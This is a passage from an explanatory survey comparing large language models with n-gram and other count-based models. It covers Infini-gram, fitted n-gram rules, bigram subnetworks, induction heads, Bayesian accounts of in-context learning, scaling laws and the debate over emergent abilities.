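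The model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Each sentence's probability is a product of five factors, so the factors for the grammatical order are on average about 11 times larger. Both sentences contain the same words, which largely removes the effect of word frequency. That matters because Chomsky also complained, in Manning's summary, that probabilities mix in facts about the world. For example, "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to grammar.

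Pereira claims only to have met this particular challenge. The result doesn't address Chomsky's argument from nested dependencies, and a probability is not a judgement of grammaticality. To generalise to unseen word pairs, a model must share parameters between words, but the result shows that it need not be large or a neural network. Pereira compares an unconstrained model to a curve with so many adjustable coefficients that it fits every observation but predicts new ones badly.

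The class model is still very limited because it uses only the previous word and reduces it to one of 16 classes, which can carry at most 4 bits of information. Bengio's vectors carry more, and a transformer can combine thousands of such vectors, so by this measure class models and large networks differ in degree. Both differ more sharply from a model that keeps every word sequence separate.

### Counting five trillion tokens

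Jiacheng Liu and colleagues tested the limits of counting each word sequence separately. Their system, *Infini-gram*, counts sequences of any length in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

These sequences include at least 2 quadrillion different ones, too many to store in a table. Infini-gram instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted texts are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The four that begin with "a" are next to each other, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last, without reading the ones between. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Infini-gram can count a sequence of any length in about 20 milliseconds.

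Infini-gram shortens the context only until the context itself occurs somewhere in the corpus, then predicts from the tokens that followed it there. An ordinary backoff model keeps shortening the context until it finds one that the next token has followed. Because the length of Infini-gram's match doesn't depend on the token being predicted, its probabilities sum to one without further correction. But the rule again gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matched context. In the three sentences, "the dog" occurs once, before "sat", so "sat" has a probability of 1 and "ran" has 0.

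Liu and colleagues tested its predictions using a smaller corpus of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if it gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

| Model or case | Agreement with the actual next token |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 29% |
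| Infini-gram, all tokens | 47% |
| Infini-gram, at least 15 preceding tokens found in the corpus | Above 75% |
| Infini-gram, only one next token ever seen after the matched context | 75% |

The 5-gram model used the same text, so the 18-point gain came from longer matches, not more data. The median match was still only six tokens long. Liu and colleagues found that the longer-match model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was poor at recalling facts, such as predicting the first token of a name.

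More than half of all tokens fell into the group in the table's last row, where the model gives one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. In a quarter of these cases, the actual next token was a different one. So even with 360 billion tokens of data, at least one token in eight had a probability of zero, as in the example of "the dog ran". For this reason, Liu and colleagues did not calculate a perplexity for the model by itself.

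Mixing solves that problem. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of Infini-gram's probabilities and those of a neural model, giving different weights to the all-or-nothing predictions and the rest. The perplexities below are for the Pile's test set. (The GPT and Llama models divide text into tokens differently, so their rows are not comparable with each other.)

| Neural model | Alone | Mixed with Infini-gram |
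|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.86 | 13.58 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 |

Larger models in the same family improve less, but they all improve. GPT-Neo improved even though it had trained on the Pile itself, so its parameters had not retained everything in the counts. After another 1.4 trillion tokens were added to the counted text, the mixture using the 13-billion-parameter Llama reached 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Adding a lookup would hardly help neural models if they already computed their probabilities by looking up the longest match.

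### What unlimited matching writes

The rule also means that Infini-gram would sooner or later reproduce a training document word for word if it generated text by itself. Suppose the longest suffix of the prompt found in the corpus occurs there only once. The model outputs the token that came next in that passage. The match is now one token longer and still has only one source, so the model outputs the following token too, and continues until the document ends. If the suffix occurs in several passages, each new token can only keep or reduce the number that still match.

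A short window prevents this, because the bigram model looks only at the previous word and so can switch from one training sentence to another. When the corpus also contained "a dog ran", the bigram model gave "the dog ran" a probability of 1/8. Infini-gram would still give it zero, because "the dog" occurs only before "sat". Lengthening the context therefore improves a pure counting model's predictions but makes it worse at composing text.

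Liu and colleagues did not report on text generated by Infini-gram alone. They report from preliminary experiments that mixing it with a neural model may not help with open-ended writing and can even harm it. The counts sometimes led the mixture to produce a completely irrelevant token, after which the text went off topic.

They also used Infini-gram to study neural models, giving Llama-2 and several smaller models the first 50 tokens of various documents and looking up the continuations in the corpus. When the models sampled at random from the most probable tokens, the matches were about as long as those for human text. When they always took the most probable token, the matches were longer than for human text, and slightly longer still for larger models. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models memorise more and tend to copy more. So neural models copy some of the time,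 but if a model worked by longest match, its matches would keep growing to the end of a document.

### Rules chosen after the fact

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites a proof that, with the right parameters, a transformer can exactly reproduce any n-gram model. But when researchers made up n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities and trained transformers on their output, the transformers learned them less well than simply counting word sequences did. One would expect this, because a transformer uses the same parameters for every context. What it learns about the words after "dog" also affects its predictions after "cat", which causes errors if the two sets of probabilities are unrelated.

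Human language is not arbitrary in this way, so the experiment doesn't settle what transformers do with ordinary text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and then looked for count-based rules that gave the same predictions on new text.

His rules are more flexible than those of an ordinary n-gram model. For each of up to seven preceding tokens, a rule can keep the token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog". There are several hundred such rules, and for each prediction Nguyen picked the one whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's.

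| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting rule has the same top prediction as the transformer | 79% | 68% |
| A single backoff rule has the same top prediction | 57% | 44% |
| The transformer's top prediction is the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

In one story, the transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word was "climb". The best-fitting rule, which counts what follows a full stop, then any one token, then "loved to", also predicted "play". A rule can match the transformer's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

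The figures of 79 and 68 per cent are impressive, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with several hundred rules to choose from, one can usually find a match. Predicting the transformer's output in advance also requires a method for choosing the rule, and the only one in the table, backoff, does much worse. Nguyen calls his rules a description and not an explanation, because they give no way to know beforehand which rule will fit or why.

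Matching the top prediction is also a weaker test than matching the probabilities. Nguyen measured what share of the probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. Even with the best-fitting rule, this share averaged 27 per cent on TinyStories and about 39 per cent on Wikipedia.

Nguyen also trained the same network five times on the same text, in a different order each time. Where the five versions made similar predictions, a rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training text. As training went on, the transformer moved away from rules that used up to four tokens but kept getting closer to those that used six or seven. Nguyen thinks the best current models go well beyond rules of this type. For example, a request for a rhyming poem about mathematics can't be met by matching its literal words to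 training text. He speculates that similar rules might work with categories of words instead of single tokens, which would make them more like Pereira's classes than Infini-gram.

### The peak of 98 per cent

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter test than Nguyen, using one fixed formula for each model instead of letting the rule vary with every prediction. They studied 1,418 model instances, most of them the same models saved at different points in training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two newer designs that process text more like a recurrent network.

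The researchers took tens of thousands of words in sentences that none of the models had trained on, and tried to predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each word. Their formula was a weighted sum of three quantities:

- how common the word is in general,
- its 5-gram probability, with backoff,
- how similar its vector is to the average vector of the words before it.

The third quantity comes from vectors learned by a separate, simpler program and is not a count of word sequences, so even a perfect fit would not have shown that the models behave like n-gram tables.

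The paper's abstract gives the striking figure that these quantities explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This is a peak from early in training. Depending on the model, the best fit lay between 86 and 98 per cent, at the moment when word frequency had its strongest influence. A model at that stage has mostly learned which words are common. Michaelov and colleagues describe three phases:

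1. The influence of word frequency rises steeply, and so does that of similarity to the context.
2. Word frequency loses influence while the 5-gram probability gains it.
3. The weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

The fit drops sharply after its peak, and furthest for the largest models, though even for them it never falls below 50 per cent. In this last phase the larger models also begin to do better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the larger models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues by then. The same sequence of phases appeared in all three designs, which suggests that it comes from the task of predicting text rather than from anything special about transformers.

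A fit of 50 per cent or more is still a strong relationship. But two good predictors of English will largely agree however they work, because both approximate the same language. As the paper notes, a common word is by definition more likely to occur again, so any good model has to reflect word frequency to some degree. The test material may also have favoured the formula, because the words appeared in single sentences, where a model cannot use a context of thousands of tokens.

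Nguyen's results do not necessarily conflict with the finding about size. On Wikipedia, his best-fitting rules matched a model with 1.4 billion parameters slightly more often than one with 160 million (65 against 64 per cent, by the measure he used for this comparison). But the rule may change with each prediction, so the rules can still match a model that is moving away from any single formula. The two studies also covered different ranges of size, and only Michaelov and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters.

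### A bigram model inside a transformer

All of these comparisons concern outputs. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) instead examines the internals of GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, to test whether part of a transformer acts as a bigram model.

The method leaves the trained parameters unchanged and searches for a subset to keep. It gives each parameter a switch that starts between off and on, then gradually forces the switch fully off or fully on. The search favours small subsets with which the network gives the probabilities of a bigram model when all other parameters are set to zero. The method always keeps the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

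In every model, the search found a subset of parameters whose losses on individual tokens correlated with those of a bigram model at more than 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the model's size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, a subset with 0.17 per cent of the parameters outside the token vectors reached a correlation of 0.96. Most of the subset lay in the small networks that process each position separately, especially in the first layer. This is plausible because a bigram prediction doesn't need attention to earlier tokens.

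Finding such a subset is weak evidence on its own, because Chang and Bergen also found subsets with some resemblance to a bigram model in untrained networks, although the correlations were lower. Removing the subset is a better test. When they removed it from trained networks and kept everything else, the loss rose drastically, and the text became incoherent and repeated a single common token. Removing a random subset of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

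So these transformers contain something like a bigram model and depend on it, which is the best evidence in this line of research that they share a mechanism with earlier language models. The rest of the network may still work differently. A person who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper needs memorised products such as 7 × 6, but the method as a whole is not a lookup. The first layer also feeds every later one, so damaging it will ruin whatever the later layers do.

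The complete networks behave much less like bigram models than the subsets do. Their correlations with bigram losses ranged from 0.74 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.58 for the larger versions of GPT-2. The remaining parameters therefore change the predictions considerably. To find out how, Chang and Bergen suggest starting from the bigram subset and adding other parts of the network back one at a time.

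## Learning a task from the prompt

A bigram table doesn't change after a program has counted its corpus. If someone types "the dog ran" and then "the dog", the three-sentence bigram table still gives "ran" a probability of zero. GPT-3's parameters don't change while it processes a prompt either, but its predictions can depend on pairings and tasks that appear for the first time in that prompt. In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. Brown and colleagues presented it as GPT-3's main advance, though GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it.

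### GPT-3's results in 2020

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without this further training, using three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100 examples, depending on how many fit in the context window.

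One set of tests used arithmetic questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 50 solved problems in the few-shot prompt. Only an exact answer counted as correct.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers. Its mistakes often consisted of failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But it hadn't learned a reliable method, because someone who can add column by column doesn't fail three times out of four when the numbers reach four digits. (Later models do far better.)

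Arithmetic is a poor test of learning from the prompt, however, because the training text contained a lot of it. GPT-3 got 76.9 per cent of the two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues therefore also invented tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to restore a word whose letters had been cycled, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". They tested eight models of different sizes on this task, four of which appear here.

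| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples | Gain from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 4.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 14.5 points |
| 13 billion | 2.6% | 15.1% | 27.7% | 25.1 points |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 34.2 points |

Without examples, even the largest model almost always failed. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens and had the same context window, so the widening gap comes from network size and the extra computation it requires. Size did not help with every task. No model could restore words spelled backwards, and even with 100 examples GPT-3 managed fewer than 1 per cent.

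Sometimes the examples only clarify what the user wants. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage shows that exactly one word is missing, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and added solved examples, GPT-3's score rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent. With only one example, its score was 72.5 per cent, and the smallest model's score fell by almost 20 points even with several examples. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

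### How an induction head copies a pairing

Researchers have worked out one mechanism of in-context learning in detail, the induction head. Each attention layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the prompt "the dog ran . the dog", it finds the earlier "dog" and copies "ran".

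1. In an earlier layer, another head makes each position attend to the token just before it and copy that token's identity. The vector at "ran" now also records "preceded by dog".
2. In a later layer, the final "dog" produces a query that matches the record "preceded by dog". Only one of the six positions has it. If a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the softmax gives "ran" a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 5), or 0.97.
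3. The induction head copies the identity of "ran" to the final position, which raises the probability of "ran" as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because "ran" and the second "dog" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Ordinary attention heads acquire the mechanism during training, without anyone programming it in.

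A bigram table stores a separate number for "dog ran", while an induction head applies the same rule to any pair, including two random tokens that never occurred together in training. Bengio's network had to be trained, changing its parameters, before "ran" became more likely after "dog". An induction head makes "ran" more likely from the prompt, with its parameters fixed.

### When induction heads appear

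*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers at successive points in their training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

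As one would expect, on the opening of a Harry Potter novel the models became better at completing the name "Dursley" after it had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes that appear together could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models directly. One-layer transformers normally form no induction heads and show little in-context learning. The researchers changed the design so that each position's key could include information from the previous token, which normally requires an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

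They did not remove induction heads from their largest models, so the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning in those models is only correlational. Other mechanisms that combine several layers may form at the same time as induction heads, and larger models have more heads available for them.

Literal copying can't explain much of what GPT-3 does with examples. In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", an induction head that matched only "was" would make "German" and "Indian" more likely, but the right answer, "Polish", isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also match by category. One of their tests used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether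 the second was an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads show that a copying mechanism can support more abstract matching, but they are only a few examples.

### A bigram model built from the prompt

An induction head can also use several earlier occurrences instead of copying from one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so to predict well, a network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself instead of memorising them from earlier chains.

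For *k* states, the best estimate of the probability that state *j* follows state *i* is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where *c* is the number of times *j* has followed *i* so far, and *N* is the number of times anything has followed *i*. This is add-one smoothing, applied to the prompt instead of a corpus. In the sequence "a b a a b a b", "b" has had a successor twice, and it was "a" both times. The estimate for "a" as the next letter is therefore (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4.

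The networks came close to this optimum in stages. At first they gave all states equal probability, which would be 1/2 for "a" in the example. They then relied for a long time on how often each state had occurred, which would give about 4/7, before switching quickly to counting pairs. The second stage seems to have slowed learning, because networks learned faster from chains in which single-state frequencies were uninformative. Edelman and colleagues also found that attention heads in the trained two-layer networks behaved like the two steps of an induction head, while a one-layer network never reached the solution. With three heads per layer, transformers could also learn trigram statistics in context.

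In this experiment, a trained network therefore produces almost the same output as a smoothed bigram model. But the network's parameters contain a method for building such a model from any suitable sequence, whereas an ordinary bigram model's parameters are fixed counts from one corpus. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) cautions that the experiment assumed unlimited training data, a more favourable condition than natural text provides.

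### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain in-context learning without referring to any particular mechanism. Documents are consistent over long stretches. A biography continues differently from a recipe, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what sort of document it has been given. Examples in a prompt provide the same kind of evidence about a task:

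$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{next} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi is theirs, and some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose that in one document out of ten, the words "was" after a person's name introduce a nationality with probability 0.6. In the other nine they usually introduce an occupation, and a nationality with probability only 0.1. To keep things simple, suppose too that a document naming a nationality always names the right one. After "Albert Einstein was German", Bayes' rule gives the nationality task a probability of

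$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4$$

Each further example multiplies the odds by six.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The model's parameters stay the same throughout. It only conditions on more text, as every language model does.

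Real prompts are less natural than this, because few documents jump straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training text perfectly still approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the task than the unnatural transitions obscure. Their proof assumes that the text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task, and that the prompt's task is one of those tasks.

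On this account, in-context learning is ordinary conditional prediction done well, which supports the view that large language models are the same mathematical type as earlier models. A mixture of hidden Markov models is itself a hidden Markov model whose states also record the task, so a design from the 1960s could in principle learn in context. The account is equally compatible with a new ability. With the older models in practical use, a user could not give examples to select one of a range of tasks learned from general text. By the criterion of tasks, this is a substantial difference between GPT-3 and a trigram model.

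Actual models may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction, so the average of its possible updated probabilities must equal its current probability. After one example in the table, the nationality task has probability 0.4. The next example will show a nationality with probability 0.3, which would raise the task's probability to 0.8. Otherwise it falls to about 0.23. The average, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.23, is still 0.4. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this condition. By contrast, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes transformers that learned linear relationships from examples in the prompt as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Bayesian inference is therefore better understood as an ideal that trained models approximate to varying degrees.

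### Cache models

Long before GPT-3, engineers had built language models that adapted to recent text. Someone dictating a letter about elephants will probably say "elephant" again, so a cache model tracks recent words and mixes their frequencies with an ordinary model's predictions.

Suppose the mixture gives the old three-sentence bigram table a weight of 0.8 and the cache a weight of 0.2. In "the dog ran . the dog", "ran" is one of six tokens, so its probability after "dog" rises from 0 to 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.03. But "the" has occurred twice, so it gains twice as much, although it rarely follows "dog" in English. A cache that counts word pairs does better. The only word it has recorded after "dog" is "ran", so it raises the probability of "ran" to 0.2.

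Neural cache models come closer to induction heads. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) describes a model that stores a recurrent network's internal vectors from recent positions, along with the words that followed. It raises the probability of words that followed vectors similar to the current one, so even a new word becomes predictable after appearing once. With 500 stored positions, the model reached a perplexity of 72.1, compared with 90.3 for an earlier recurrent network with a cache and other additions. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the memory to millions of positions.

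These caches can raise the probability only of words that have already occurred. They would promote "German" and "Indian" after "Marie Curie was", and in the arithmetic test they would promote the answers to earlier problems. They also act only after the network has finished computing. In a transformer, by contrast, later layers can receive what an induction head has copied and may use it to work out a word that isn't in the prompt.

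### Scale, architecture and training text

The two-layer networks show that in-context learning doesn't require a large model, and it doesn't require attention either. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated by five hidden Markov models. The table gives each network's accuracy with 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

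| Network | Parameters | Loss on new text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The smallest network, a recurrent one, did best, perhaps because recurrent networks resemble the process that generated this text. Xie and colleagues note that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one despite having the same loss, and suggest that size helps in-context learning in ways that loss doesn't capture. The evidence for this is weak, because the margins of error overlap and the 12-layer transformer did slightly better with a vocabulary of 150.

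Learning from examples in the prompt depended on the training text as well as the network. A transformer trained only on text from a single hidden Markov model gained nothing from examples, because it had never had to infer which of several tasks it faced. Training on text with random transitions between tokens didn't help either. A fixed bigram table could not learn in context even if it were built from a varied corpus, because it predicts each token from only the previous one.

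Olsson and colleagues found about 0.4 nats of in-context learning in models of very different sizes, whereas the benefit of examples in GPT-3's word test grew from 4 to 34 points. Both results can be true because they measure different things. Loss averages over all the tokens in ordinary text. Repeated names and phrases probably account for much of the gain there, and skill at an unusual task would barely change the average. Larger models are also already better at predicting the 50th token, so reducing their loss by another 0.4 nats may be harder. A small network can therefore have the basic ability, while a much larger one can apply it to more difficult tasks.

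In-context learning also occurs in smaller models, although it is commonly said to require very large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a new kind of learning that emerged in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* likewise says it is not apparent in smaller models. Those descriptions may be fair for useful performance on difficult tasks in 2020.

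### What examples can and cannot add

Some evidence suggests that in-context learning only selects among tasks a model met in training, rather than teaching it new ones. Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on prompts from hidden Markov models that were absent from their training text. Bayes' rule may explain this failure, because a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) cites a finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that replacing the answers in a prompt with random ones hardly affected performance on certain text tasks. In those cases the examples can't have taught the model how to get from question to answer, though they may have indicated the subject and format.

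Other results don't fit mere selection from a list. Edelman and colleagues' networks estimated chains that weren't in their training data, although all the chains belonged to one family. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which transformers also generalised to new classes of mathematical function. GPT-3's accuracy on the cycled words rose from 3.7 to 37.9 per cent. Brown and colleagues took such gains as a sign of real learning from the prompt, but admitted they couldn't be certain that the task was missing from the training text. The distinction between selection and learning is partly one of level, since a model can learn a new rule by a method it acquired in training.

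Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always improve a model's predictions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with context windows of 128,000 tokens on artificial languages that follow exact rules. In tests with up to 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens, the models' loss stopped falling and later rose. The rise is better evidence of a limitation than the plateau, because an ideal learner wouldn't get worse with more examples. The plateau alone could mean that a model had learned everything predictable about the language.

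In a theoretical argument, *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) treats examples as a temporary change to one of the model's parameter matrices. The rank of this change, meaning the number of independent directions in which it acts, can't exceed *d*, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The paper concludes that the capacity to absorb new information is limited. But the same limit applies to any change to a *d* × *d* matrix, including one made by ordinary training, so it doesn't show that examples are a weaker way to teach a model than training.

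A model may also form an internal representation from the prompt but be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models can encode the meanings a prompt gives to words without being able to apply those meanings flexibly in other tasks. Models that write out intermediate steps partly overcome this problem, though the researchers don't yet know how.

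## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

GPT-3 gained more than smaller models from examples in its prompt, and on the cycled-word test the gain grew steadily with size. Other abilities seem to have appeared suddenly. Gradual improvement suggests that larger models do the same thing better, whereas many people take sudden new abilities as a sign that the models have become different in kind. The best evidence for gradual improvement is the loss.

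### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. With plenty of text and long enough training, the loss in nats closely followed a formula in the number of parameters N:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This is a power law, so each doubling of the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84.

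| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Average probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 0.06 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 0.09 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 0.14 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 0.19 |

The average is a geometric mean, e^-L, and the last two rows extrapolate beyond the models in the study. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and computation. The network's shape hardly mattered; a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

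Kaplan and colleagues also wrongly advised that, with ten times as much computation, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, so they underestimated how well short training works by measuring its losses partway through long runs, when the rate was still high.

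Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss of an ideal predictor, since even perfect knowledge of English would leave some uncertainty about the next token. The other terms measure the extra loss from making a model too small or training it on too little text. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text.

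| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better on almost every test, and also outperformed GPT-3, which has 2.5 times as many parameters. The exact constants are less certain than the general pattern. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and challenged the confidence intervals for this fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve where a pure power law would give a straight line.

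Neither formula contains a threshold size above which a model becomes different in kind. But small changes in average loss can accompany large changes on other measures. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 3 per cent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

### Abilities absent from smaller models

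*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and infers that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For tasks given through examples in the prompt, the paper counts an ability as emergent only if performance stays at the level of guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, a test quoted in *Emergence*.

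In one example, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and accuracy began to rise at 13 billion parameters. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half the answers right, and even the full GPT-3 did no better. Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, was the first model to score above that level.

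Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends on which models are available for comparison. The two largest versions of GPT-3 have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an improvement between them could be spread over a thirteenfold increase in size. Graphs of these results also usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, where an increase from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters takes up the same space as an increase from 1 billion to 10 billion.

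The threshold can also depend on how researchers prompt the model. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) complained that GPT-3's developers had used very poor prompts for some tasks, including Word in Context. A method published in March 2021 instead used a program to learn the prompt. With this method, GPT models matched similarly sized models from BERT, an earlier family of transformers, on the set of tests that includes Word in Context. This makes 540 billion parameters a doubtful minimum for Word in Context, although it doesn't show that the smaller models had mastered that task.

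In another of nost's examples, OpenAI researchers had asked models of different sizes who the first and second American presidents were. Models with about 100 million parameters seemed to answer "George Washington" for every president, and only those with about 3 billion got the order right. But when nost gave smaller models a chronological list of presidents, the correct next name was often among their ten most probable. A score that counts only the top answer would have missed this partial knowledge.

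### The effect of all-or-nothing scores

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo generalised this worry into an objection to Wei and colleagues, arguing that many jumps come from the scoring and not from the models. For example, if a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

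| Probability per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column rises by smaller and smaller steps, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.6, a model has a 55 per cent chance of getting no complete answer right on a 100-question test, so researchers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

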